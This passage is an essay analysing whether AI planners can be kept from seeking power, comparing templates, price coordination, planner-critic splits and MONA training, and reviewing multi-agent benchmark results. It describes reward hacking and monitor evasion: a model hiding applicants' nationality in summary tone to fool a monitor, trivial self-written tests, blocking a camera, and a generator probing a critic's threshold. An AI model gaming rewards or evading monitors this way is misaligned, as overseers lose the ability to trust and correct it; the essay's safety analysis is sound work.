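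The essay bears more directly on whether a planner has aims of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning ability without a hidden agenda seems possible in principle. owencb is less sure that it is possible in practice, because developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals, and someone could also do so on purpose. Carlsmith's example doesn't settle this, because the company's system pursues earnings at the company's request and could stop as soon as the company asked for something else.

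The four functions may also be harder to separate than they look in a diagram. To plan the purchase, the system needs to know what price the port's owner would accept. The simplest way to find out is to make an offer, but that is already an action, and it alerts the owner. The goal also affects what counts as a good understanding of the situation, since a predictor built to forecast earnings might leave out the dockers who would lose their jobs. One of the essay's writers has since acknowledged that it raises many more questions than it answers, and finds it most useful for avoiding confused assumptions. The essay does show that it often doesn't help to ask whether a single component is an agent.

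### When people supply the strategy

Planning and strategic awareness can also come from people rather than from the AI system. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no model of what centrifuges were for. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and decided what the damage was meant to achieve. A much more capable AI system could also lack strategic awareness and still do enormous harm when used by someone who understood power well.

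The shipping company could do the same on a small scale. Suppose its developers remove everything about rivals from the earnings predictor. The system recommends the six ships. A director who knows the coast can still type, "Assume we own the port and that traffic stays the same when charges double", and ask for the best plan. She has supplied the missing model of power herself, and the system will work out the loan, the purchase and the timetable of charges.

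This only moves the agency around, as Carlsmith's first clause would suggest, since the director and the software together still have the capability, the planning and the awareness. But it matters whether people or software supply the strategy. When people supply it, police, regulators and colleagues can look for the instructions those people give and the money they move, and a company can control who has access to the software. If the software supplies the strategy instead, someone has to work out what the models represent and what their outputs trigger.

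Misuse by a person is also a different risk from the one in Carlsmith's report, which is about AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. The case of a ruthless director is evidence that a planner with no model of power can still produce a plan for getting it, but not that the planner has aims of its own.

A human director who has to supply the strategic judgement at every important step can run only a few such schemes at once. To run a thousand, she will need another service to supply that judgement.

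## Ways to keep power and stakes out of the planner, and what each costs

If a planner has no information about funders, suppliers and rivals, it can't work out how to get more from them. Developers could try to build such a planner by leaving those subjects to people or other components. Those people or components must still have the information, as the shipping director did when she told her software to assume the company owned the port. We can compare four designs by where they keep that information and what the system loses.

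### A fixed template

In the simplest design, people divide up the goal themselves. The foundation's staff might write a template that takes every candidate drug through the same steps: simulate it, test it on cells, test it on mice, run a small trial and review the results. The planner receives the steps, their order, how long each takes, and a list of available machines and staff. It returns a timetable. It never decides whether to start a trial or ask a funder for money, so it doesn't need to represent either choice. The staff model power instead, or at least they did when they wrote the template.

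A scheduler like this might still calculate that a second scanner would finish the programme three weeks earlier. That figure is a kind of shadow price, and so a little information about power. But the template has no step for acquiring scanners, so the figure has an effect only if a person reads it and buys a scanner.

The main drawback is that the planner can't change the method. Central planners of whole economies had a similar problem. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* describes a technique called material balances, which it says was the most common in practice. A planning bureau starts with a fixed list of final goods. Each industry multiplies its target by a fixed recipe to find the inputs it needs, and the bureau adds those inputs to the targets of the industries that supply them. They repeat this until the additions become negligible. The calculations are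 easy and the industries report very little. But the book also quotes the economist Benjamin Ward's objections that the industries have no alternative methods to choose from, that nobody checks whether the targets are attainable, and that the procedure doesn't optimise anything.

The cancer template has the same weakness. If a new blood test makes the mouse experiments pointless for half the drugs, the planner will keep scheduling them until somebody rewrites the template. This matters little when testing 300 compounds in the same way, but a lot in research, where each result is supposed to change the next step. The staff will be tempted to let the planner skip a step, then replace one, then add one. Each permission may be sensible, but after enough of them the planner will be deciding how to divide up the goal.

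The staff can write a power-seeking step into the template, much as the shipping director supplied her own strategy, so the planner's ignorance doesn't make the template safe.

### Coordination by prices

A more flexible design lets each worker choose its own methods but tells it about scarcity only through prices. *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) showed how to do this for linear programs, problems like the earlier one about trials and simulations, where the goal and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition*, people often use the method when some of the limits separate into blocks with no variables in common. Each block becomes a subproblem for one worker, and a coordinating program, usually called the master problem, keeps the limits that the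 workers share.

Suppose two laboratories share a supercomputer that is available for nine days a month. The tumour laboratory can get 12 results from its first four days and 4 more from the next four. The molecule laboratory can get 12 results from its first six days and 2 more from the next four. Neither can use more time than that. The coordinator knows that nine days are available but knows nothing about what the laboratories can do with them.

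The coordinator first announces a price of zero for each day. Each laboratory replies with the plan that gives it the most results after subtracting the price of the days it uses. The coordinator then finds the best mixture of the plans received so far, which can include fractions of plans. It works out how many results one more day would add and announces that number as the new price.

| Price per day | Tumour laboratory's plan | Molecule laboratory's plan | Results from the best mixture | Value of one more day |
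|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 days, 16 results | 10 days, 14 results | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 4 days, 12 results | 6 days, 12 results | 22 | 2 |
| 2 | No better plan | No better plan | 22 | 2 |

In the first round, the best mixture is all of the tumour laboratory's plan and a tenth of the molecule laboratory's, which gives 16 + 1.4 = 17.4 results. At a price of 1.4, the tumour laboratory drops its last four days, because they produce only one result each. The coordinator can now combine its four-day plan with five-sixths of the molecule laboratory's six-day plan, which gives 12 + 10 = 22 results. At a price of 2, neither laboratory can offer a better plan, so the procedure stops. Dantzig and Wolfe report that the procedure always finishes in a finite number of rounds.

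The tumour laboratory never learns that the computer has nine days, or that another laboratory wants them. It would see a price of 2 whether the shortage came from a broken machine or a rival bank. This gives mathematical support, at least for this kind of problem, to Drexler's claim that individual services can do excellent work with no model of power.

The coordinator, by contrast, has no information about tumours, because each plan reaches it as a pair of numbers, but it holds the shared limit and calculates exactly what a tenth day would be worth. Albert and Hahnel describe a related scheme by the economist Edmond Malinvaud that divides knowledge similarly. Each firm knows only its own technology, while the central bureau knows the available resources and the objective. These procedures concentrate knowledge about resources in the component that combines the services, which is the component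 Ngo was worried about. The coordinator needs no model of whoever owns the supercomputer as long as the nine days are fixed, but if somebody lets it rent a tenth, it has already calculated the most it should pay.

The direction of the messages also affects who knows what. *Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965) has the centre hand out quantities instead of prices. In Albert and Hahnel's description, each sector replies with its own shadow prices. If the centre gave the tumour laboratory six days and the molecule laboratory three, the tumour laboratory would report that another day was worth 1 result, and the molecule laboratory would report 2. The centre would then move days to the molecule laboratory. In this version, the workers do calculate what more resources would do for them.

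Coordination by prices has several drawbacks. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices will lead a company's divisions to the best overall result if they decide independently. The two laboratories are such a case. At a price slightly below 2, the molecule laboratory wants at least six days, and at a price slightly above 2, it wants none. No price makes it ask for exactly five, so the coordinator needs the authority to assign those days as well as to set prices.

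The method also works only for certain problems. According to Albert and Hahnel, it assumes that the limits are linear and that no unit's work changes what another unit can produce. They add that procedures that use only prices or only quantities can't handle increasing returns to scale. Increasing returns are common in research. A clinical trial that is five-sixths complete may show nothing if the answer depends on the last hundred patients.

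Another assumption is that the workers report truthfully. Albert and Hahnel point out that managers have incentives to misstate what their units can do, so as to influence their targets and supplies. Suppose the tumour laboratory claims that its eight-day plan yields 24 results. The coordinator gives it eight days and leaves one day for the molecule laboratory, so the two actually produce 16 + 2 = 18 results instead of 22. A laboratory service would have a reason to learn to misreport in this way if its developers scored it on its own output over many months. It would then be modelling its influence over the coordinator, which the prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

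Prices can also carry some information about stakes. The foundation could add a shared limit of 300 patients at risk, and the coordinator would then charge for patients as well as days. A laboratory would put fewer people at risk without representing what might happen to them. But a harm that nobody has written into the limits has no price, so the laboratories would ignore it.

### A planner and a critic

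Another design follows Drexler's open agency, where a generator turns a goal into candidate plans and a separate critic gives objections or a verdict on each finished plan. Developers who want a generator with little information about power can use the slow kind from the shipping company, which recombines pieces of old plans.

The critic still has to model power and stakes. Suppose its job is to reject plans that would harm people or leave them unable to control the programme. If it only searches for the phrase "exclusive contract", it will miss the plan to buy the isotope through forty middlemen. To catch that plan, it has to represent how much the reactor makes, who else needs the isotope and what they could do without it.

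Loss of control is even harder for the critic to detect. A plan might put all the programme's patient records on a supplier's servers, under an agreement that only the supplier can end. This isn't obviously sinister. To see the problem, the critic has to predict that the foundation couldn't get its records back if it tried to cancel the programme in its second year. That prediction is very close to the shutdown half of Carlsmith's test. A critic that reliably rejected such plans would need as good a model of power as the strategically aware planner that the design was meant to avoid. It would also need a good model of stakes, to recognise that a patient's death matters far more than a delayed experiment.

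So the model of power has moved to the critic. This can still be an improvement, because the critic uses the model to judge plans and doesn't have to look for ways to gain power. A critic with bad aims can pass a dangerous plan or block a good one, but it can't add a plan of its own to those the generator happens to produce.

Developers can also score the critic on something narrower than the programme's success, such as how closely its predictions of harm match the judgement of a careful panel. More money for the foundation would then not raise the critic's score. The critic would still represent power and use that representation to judge plans, but its training would not reward it for preferring plans that gain power.

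The first qualification to the claim that a critic selects nothing is that rejecting enough plans amounts to choosing. If the foundation receives five programmes and the critic vetoes four, the critic has picked the fifth. Developers can avoid this by having the critic only attach objections and letting people decide which plans to reject, but those people then have to read the objections.

The other qualification is that the generator can find the critic's limit by resubmitting plans after a rejection. Suppose the critic rejects any plan that takes more than a certain number of the reactor's 1,000 doses, without giving the generator a reason. The generator submits a plan for 500 doses, then 750 or 250 depending on the verdict, and so on. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so ten submissions are enough to find the largest number the critic will accept. The generator still has no model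 of the other hospitals, but together the two components have used the critic's model to find the most isotope they can get. If developers then train the generator on the verdicts, it will propose that number from the start.

Developers can limit how often the generator resubmits a plan, or send the critic's reasons only to people. Both measures slow the system, and a generator that never receives those reasons will keep making the same mistakes. The separation is still worth having if the critic reviews a limited number of plans, isn't rewarded for the programme's results and leaves the final choice to somebody else. Without those conditions, the generator and critic together can work much like a single planner that models power.

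### Training on one step at a time

Developers can also leave the planner's knowledge alone and change what training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Its senior author, Rohin Shah, had discussed with Wei Dai six years earlier where long-term optimisation could come from.

The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take a single step, such as flattering a user. Others need several steps that achieve little separately, and these are the ones MONA targets. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest expected total of all the rewards still to come:

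*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA keeps the first reward and replaces the rest with an overseer's approval, *A*₁, so training favours the action with the highest

*r*₁ + *A*₁.

The overseer approves an action based on how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and must judge this without observing what the action leads to. The training is therefore short-sighted, but the system can still learn far-sighted behavior that the overseer already understands.

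Suppose the cancer planner writes to a funder every month. With ordinary training, it might learn to send the letter in the week when the funder's most sceptical accountant is away, because letters sent then succeed more often. No letter contains a lie, and the staff may never notice the pattern, but the extra money leads to more results, which reinforce the timing. With MONA, the money never affects the letter's score, and the overseer sees no advantage in sending it that week, so training doesn't reinforce the timing.

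Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say that an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain approval by misleading the overseer about the letter in front of them.

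### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The score for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model got a lower measured score but wrote better code. Both models received the same rewards, and their training differed only in whether the reward for the code also reinforced the choice of tests.

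The second experiment is especially relevant to keeping information from a component. The model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

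With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but questioned those of an English teacher with the same figures. The monitor almost never flagged a problem. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

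Training on the final result gave the decision step the fact it was supposed to lack, through a summary that looked harmless. Something similar could happen to a planner that developers deliberately tell nothing about funders. If they train it together with a service that writes its weekly reports, and reward both for the programme's results, the wording of the reports may come to convey information about funders. Inspecting the planner's list of inputs wouldn't reveal this.

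The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by pushing something in front of the camera. Agents trained to look only one step ahead didn't learn to do this, while agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to. When the experimenters made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. But even when the foresight was very noisy, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating.

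These experiments are small. The language model tasks had two steps, while a research programme has thousands, and the longer task involved boxes on a grid. But the experiments do show that the same supervision can produce different behaviour when only the horizon changes.

### Where the overseer gets its foresight

The protection depends on the approval coming from the overseer's own expectations. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let an unchanging copy of a model finish each task and used the copy's result as the approval. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in its summaries again, because the copy responded to the summaries' tone.

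They list ways to produce approval in roughly decreasing order of safety. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help if the overseer completed the task. A less restrictive option is to ask whether it would help if the agent continued, which they expect will often be the right choice. The overseer could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, forecast a high score and say nothing about the cheating. The next option is to simulate what would happen, and the last is to observe the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

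Drexler's planning software scores candidate plans by simulating them, so a planner trained on those scores would fall near the less safe end of this list. His conditional rule removes the reward for persuading the client, but a simulated programme that succeeds through an unnoticed monopoly still scores highly.

MONA's effect also depends on the size of a step. Drexler's planner delivers a whole plan at once. If developers treat that as one step, MONA does nothing to prevent plan C, the five-year isotope monopoly, because the whole scheme is a single action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The foundation might therefore approve the programme one contract at a time, but the overseer would still have to notice the contracts' combined effect.

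The model of power that matters is therefore the overseer's. The planner can learn to buy computing time now if the overseer can see that it will speed up next year's simulations, or to propose exclusive contracts if the overseer admires them. MONA removes the training pressure towards ways of gaining power that the overseer doesn't understand, but plans can still involve gaining power, and the planner can still know about it. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a system may pursue a multi-step hack for some other reason, such as a character that its developers gave it. They cite a 2020 essay by Ngo that questions the value of short-sighted training.

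Using MONA also means losing good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably have discouraged it. Because of this loss, they wrote in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA and that they were studying it for much more capable ones.

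In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, has since tried replacing the perfect overseer in the box experiment with learned ones. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether the agent would do the task as intended and one to predict whether it would cheat. The approval was the first prediction minus the second.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
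|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they don't independently replicate the original training. The last row comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero may reflect weak training more than good oversight. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the cheating back. So far, the result mainly shows how much of MONA's success in this task could depend on an overseer who already knows the right answer. Heath concludes that learned approval brings the oversight problem back in a different form.

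### Harm that a planner can't represent

Giving a planner less information doesn't always make it safer. Suppose the foundation's scheduler represents follow-up visits for trial patients as two-hour tasks with no deadline. To keep the scanners busy, it postpones forty visits by six weeks. One of those patients has a failing liver, which the visit would have revealed. The new timetable still scores higher than the old one, because the scheduler measures only scanner use.

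A receptionist with the same instructions would probably have asked a doctor before moving the visits. The scheduler has no basis for asking, because its data represent postponing a patient's visit the same way as postponing a delivery of test tubes. People can add a deadline after the accident, or before it if they foresee the problem. But a planner that doesn't represent stakes can't flag which of its thousands of routine changes they should check.

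Keeping power out of the planner has a similar drawback. The foundation might want to tell its planner to leave enough isotope for other hospitals, or to keep the programme easy to cancel. The planner has to represent the other hospitals, or the act of cancelling, to follow these instructions in circumstances that nobody anticipated. A planner that doesn't represent the other hospitals can still buy up the isotope by accident through a series of separate orders.

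Models of stakes and power rely on many of the same facts, so it is hard to give the planner a detailed model of stakes while removing its model of power. A planner that can predict which hospital would lose the most patients without the isotope can also predict which hospital would pay the most for it. The shipping company's predictor set the company's port charges by estimating what rivals stood to lose.

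For a planner with a large and varied job, restricting what it can do and what its training rewards therefore looks better than trying to keep it ignorant. The foundation can fix the planner's budget, bar it from signing contracts and avoid scoring it on long-run results, while still letting it understand what a shortage does to a hospital. Ignorance is a more reasonable safeguard for narrow workers, such as the laboratories that are given only prices, provided another component monitors for the harms they can't represent.

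### Whether the limits stay outside the planner

The template, the coordinator's limits, the critic and the overseer are all outside the component they restrict. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines how much control developers keep in such places and how much they move into the trained model. This includes control over permissions, memory, error recovery and when to stop. The "Cartesian cut", named after Descartes' division between mind and body, is the boundary between a model trained mainly to predict text and the ordinary software that turns its output into actions.

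The paper compares three kinds of system. Bounded services, which in its view include Drexler's model, offer planning, forecasts or criticism while people and institutions keep the authority to act. Cartesian agents, as the paper calls them, can act, but ordinary software executes their requests and enforces many of the rules. Integrated agents learn more of the control themselves from the consequences of their actions. They may adapt better to surprises, but they are harder to audit and have fewer external points where somebody can stop them.

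Bounded services can still do harm. A planner that can't act can still affect what people believe, which options they consider and what they treat as urgent. People may also come to rely on it so much that they stop exercising control. Even without these effects, badly calibrated advice can do harm on a large scale, for example if many hospitals used the same scheduler and it made the same mistakes about follow-up visits.

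External control also has a technical drawback. A rule in the surrounding software reaches the model only if the software writes it into the prompt, and small changes in the prompt's format can change the model's behaviour. If the cancer planner's prompt omits a cancellation rule, the planner may write plans as though the programme couldn't end. An integrated agent could learn such rules from experience, so developers have a practical reason to move control into the planner.

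*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects this to happen unless somebody deliberately resists it. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of actions, and the models can then learn when to stop, which tools to use and how to recover from mistakes. The rules that used to handle these matters may remain in the software but have less influence. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how fast this is happening, but the loan experiment shows one way that training on results can bypass a barrier between two steps.

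The critic is vulnerable to the same pressure. If the foundation trains its planner and critic together and rewards both for the number of trials completed, every justified rejection lowers the critic's score. Training would gradually make the critic more lenient, even if nobody changed its instructions or its place in the system. Training the critic separately avoids this, but the foundation then has to accept fewer completed trials.

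## How well task division works in current multi-agent AI systems

Developers will be tempted to merge the planner with its critics and workers if that improves results. In 2019, Shah and Drexler disagreed about whether it would.

Shah noted that in computer vision and language processing, deep learning systems that learned a whole task from input to output had overtaken more structured systems, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He therefore expected integrated systems to beat services at most tasks eventually, though he accepted that services would come first because structured systems need less computing power. He suspected that people divide up large tasks mainly because human brains are limited. But he granted that a divided system would cope better with situations unlike those it was trained on.

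Drexler replied by email that distinct skills, such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, have few direct links with each other. He thought this was due to the tasks themselves, not human limits. If so, little is lost by separating them. He added that this holds particularly for services that do "object-level tasks", such as chemistry. A planner instead connects those services, so his argument supports separating chemistry from ancient Greek more strongly than it supports having a planner that lacks knowledge of chemistry.

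About two years later, Shah restated his view in a review of his own post. For each task, he wrote, an integrated system performs better above some level of data, computing power and model size, at least on cases like those it was trained on. Below that level, a structured system usually performs better. The level rises with the difficulty of the task, so structured systems would handle the most complex tasks that AI can do at a given time. Integrated systems would later take over those tasks, while people built new structured systems for harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI reached a little beyond human level. If he is right, a system that can run a whole cancer programme will probably be structured at first and integrated later.

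One reader of the exchange suggested testing Drexler's claim directly by training two networks on unrelated tasks, such as playing Mario and translating Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. Existing experiments are less direct. Most give finished language models different instructions, so they measure the drawbacks of dividing up a conversation, not of dividing up the training.

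### What an orchestrator writes down

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) is a first-hand account of a planner in a commercial product. When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory, because the plan could be lost when the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then starts several subagents, which search in parallel. The lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to finish, change its strategy or start more subagents. Once it finishes, another agent adds the citations.

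The lead agent mostly writes instructions for subagents. Each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. In early versions, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

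The lead agent was also bad at judging how much effort a question needed, and early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic therefore wrote rules into the prompt. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

| What the lead agent keeps track of | Who or what supplies it | What it concerns |
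|---|---|---|
| The question | The user | The goal |
| Numbers of subagents and tool uses | Anthropic's rules | Resources |
| Available tools, and which are failing | The surrounding software | Resources and obstacles |
| Missing or unreliable sources | Search results | Obstacles |
| Each subagent's task and findings | The lead agent and subagents | Other actors, all on its own side |

Nothing in this list resembles the funder, the ethics board or the rival bank in the earlier examples. The lead agent has to model other agents, but only well enough to give them clear instructions. Its resources are nearly fixed, except that it can start more subagents if the first results aren't good enough. The 50 subagents look more like poor judgement than a grab for resources, because the question didn't need them, and a rule in the prompt was a sensible remedy.

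Other designs keep similar records. Magentic-One, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, has an orchestrator that keeps a task ledger and a progress ledger. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used both ledgers in a customer service system. On each turn, their orchestrator updates the ledgers and drafts either a message to the customer or an order to look something up or change the database. These records do concern someone outside the system, the customer, who may want things that company policy forbids.

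*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reproduces the log of a system that delegates even the planning. The system's team lead creates four agents in a single turn (a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer) and writes a role description for each. The verifier's description, for instance, starts with what the verifier will receive from the solver.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

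The team in this comparison used more computing than the single agent. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra computing. But a single agent can't always use that many tokens, because its context window fills up, so dividing the task may still have made the extra tokens useful.

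Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and task prompts and a matched computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

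| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% |

The figures for software bugs and command-line tasks come from only 20 problems per combination, so small differences there mean little. The other two large differences are easier to explain. In the financial tasks, three agents could work at the same time, with one reading the news and regulations, another reading the company's filings, and a third assessing the effect on operations.

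The steps in the Minecraft tasks mostly run in sequence. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The team with an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the third job was necessary. With a fixed token budget, the team's discussion also left fewer tokens for reasoning. Across all the tasks, teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. If both spend 4,800 tokens on reasoning, the single agent has about 670 per turn and the team about 170.

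Kim and colleagues gave the financial and Minecraft tasks almost the same complexity scores, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. How well a task divides seems to depend more on how much each step relies on earlier ones. Drexler's claim about sparse links therefore fits the financial tasks well and the Minecraft tasks badly. A cancer programme contains both kinds of work. Testing 300 compounds is easy to split up, but deciding what to test after the first 50 fail depends on everything the programme has learned so far. The workers do much of the first kind of work, and the planner does the second.

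Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored about 45% on a task. This would support Shah, since integrated systems would win as models improved, but the statistical evidence is weak. The term behind the threshold is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. Yang and Shi also point out that a gain tends to shrink as the baseline rises because of how it is calculated. If the single agent has an unlucky run, its score falls and the team's apparent gain grows. The command-line tasks don't fit the rule well either, since the single agent completed only 34% of them and adding an orchestrator still made results worse.

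### Equal budgets and stronger rivals

There is a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well on an equal budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the right answer *Y*, everything the single agent can see *C*, and the messages that agents in a team pass to each other *M*. Since the team produces *M* from *C*, the messages can't carry more information about the answer than *C* does:

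*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Suppose the cancer planner has forty letters from a funder and sends another service a one-paragraph summary. A perfect reader could predict the funder's behavior at least as well from the letters as from the summary. But language models lose track of facts in long or confusing material, so a good summary might help them. Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to match a single agent when the single agent has trouble using all the material it is given.

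The experiment compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require chaining several facts, and gave each the same number of tokens for thinking. In the analysis, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. At that budget, 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams had enough to reason usefully.

Many reports of successful teams compare the team with a single answer from one model. This comparison is weak because the same model could have answered several times and taken a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with data from Choi and colleagues (2025). A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a team of five debating agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the five agents' answers before any debate was right 74.7% of the time.

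Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that, across nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below rivals of this stronger kind. Those studies overlap with the ones in this section, so the average isn't independent confirmation. In a separate experiment with one open model, each agent held a different part of the evidence, a setup where discussion should help most, but the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

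In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with an explicit planner only matched a single agent's score of 0.739, even with two to three times the computing.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined six programs that automatically design teams of AI agents. The teams mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, although some cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics with the strongest models. The programs also did little to fit the team to the task. For example, one relied more heavily on debate for a set of science questions than for the harder mathematics.

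Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a team. Each problem gives thirty days of share prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to work out which investor could reach a certain profit or loss first, or last. The calculations for each investor are separate. People designed a team for this task, in which a language model turns the question into a standard form and an ordinary computer program coordinates the work. The program sends each investor's case to one agent that finds the prices and another that does the sums, then compares the results itself.

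This design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% at about the same cost as the five-answer vote. The best automatic design added only 6 points and cost nearly twice as much. Dividing up a task can therefore help a lot, but here people had worked out the division beforehand. The program that coordinates the agents has no model of power and doesn't need one, because every problem has the same structure. It closely resembles the fixed template and would be equally unable to handle a different task.

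The same design raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, from 26.1% to 36.1% but didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in the individual steps. This fits poorly with the view that structure mainly compensates for a model's weakness. It is compatible with Shah's later view, since better models bring harder tasks within reach of a structured system.

*WybeCoder* (2026) is a system that writes software and proves it correct. Dividing the work into subgoals produced better results than a single sequence of attempts with Gemini 3, but worse results with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. It also made the system's progress easier for people to follow. Drexler wants divided systems partly for this reason, and a developer who agreed with him might accept a somewhat lower score to get that benefit.

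### When the task includes another person

None of these tasks requires the planner to deal with anyone outside the system. Yang and Shi tested tasks that do, using simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The customers reveal information gradually, change their minds and ask for things that the rules forbid. Yang and Shi's multi-agent system had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. The single agent did all of this in one conversation.

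Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did much worse than the single agent, scoring 28 points lower on average in the main analysis. Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic checks, the team lost in 12 and tied in one. Yang and Shi also removed the team's budget limit in two cases where the 45% rule predicted that a team would help. At best, the team then matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

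The result depends partly on which language model plays the customer. In the one tied case, the team gained a 10-point lead when a different model played the customer. The team's design was also flawed, because only the database agent, and not the orchestrator, had the descriptions of what the database tools would accept. The database agent failed to carry out about three-quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't rerun the full experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the 28 points comes from dividing the task.

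I think the flaw is informative anyway.

The missing descriptions were harmless technical details, but without them the planner gave its workers instructions they couldn't follow. Developers who withhold information from a planner for safety could easily cause similar problems by accident.

Yang and Shi also found that the policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. The adviser responded only when the orchestrator queried it, and the database agent could not refuse an order. In contrast, a critic of the kind Drexler has in mind would examine every plan. Yang and Shi outlined a version in which the adviser could veto orders and messages, but they didn't test it.

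Customer service gives some support to Ngo's doubts about dividing an overseer, because whoever talks to the customer has to keep updating their impression of what the customer wants. A planner negotiating with a funder or an ethics board would have to do much the same.

### The same model in every role

Drexler's 2019 report describes components that developers train, each for a specific job. But in current systems, the planner and the workers often differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read so far. Yang and Shi used one model for the orchestrator, the database agent and the adviser. Anthropic's lead agent and subagents ran on two general language models of different sizes.

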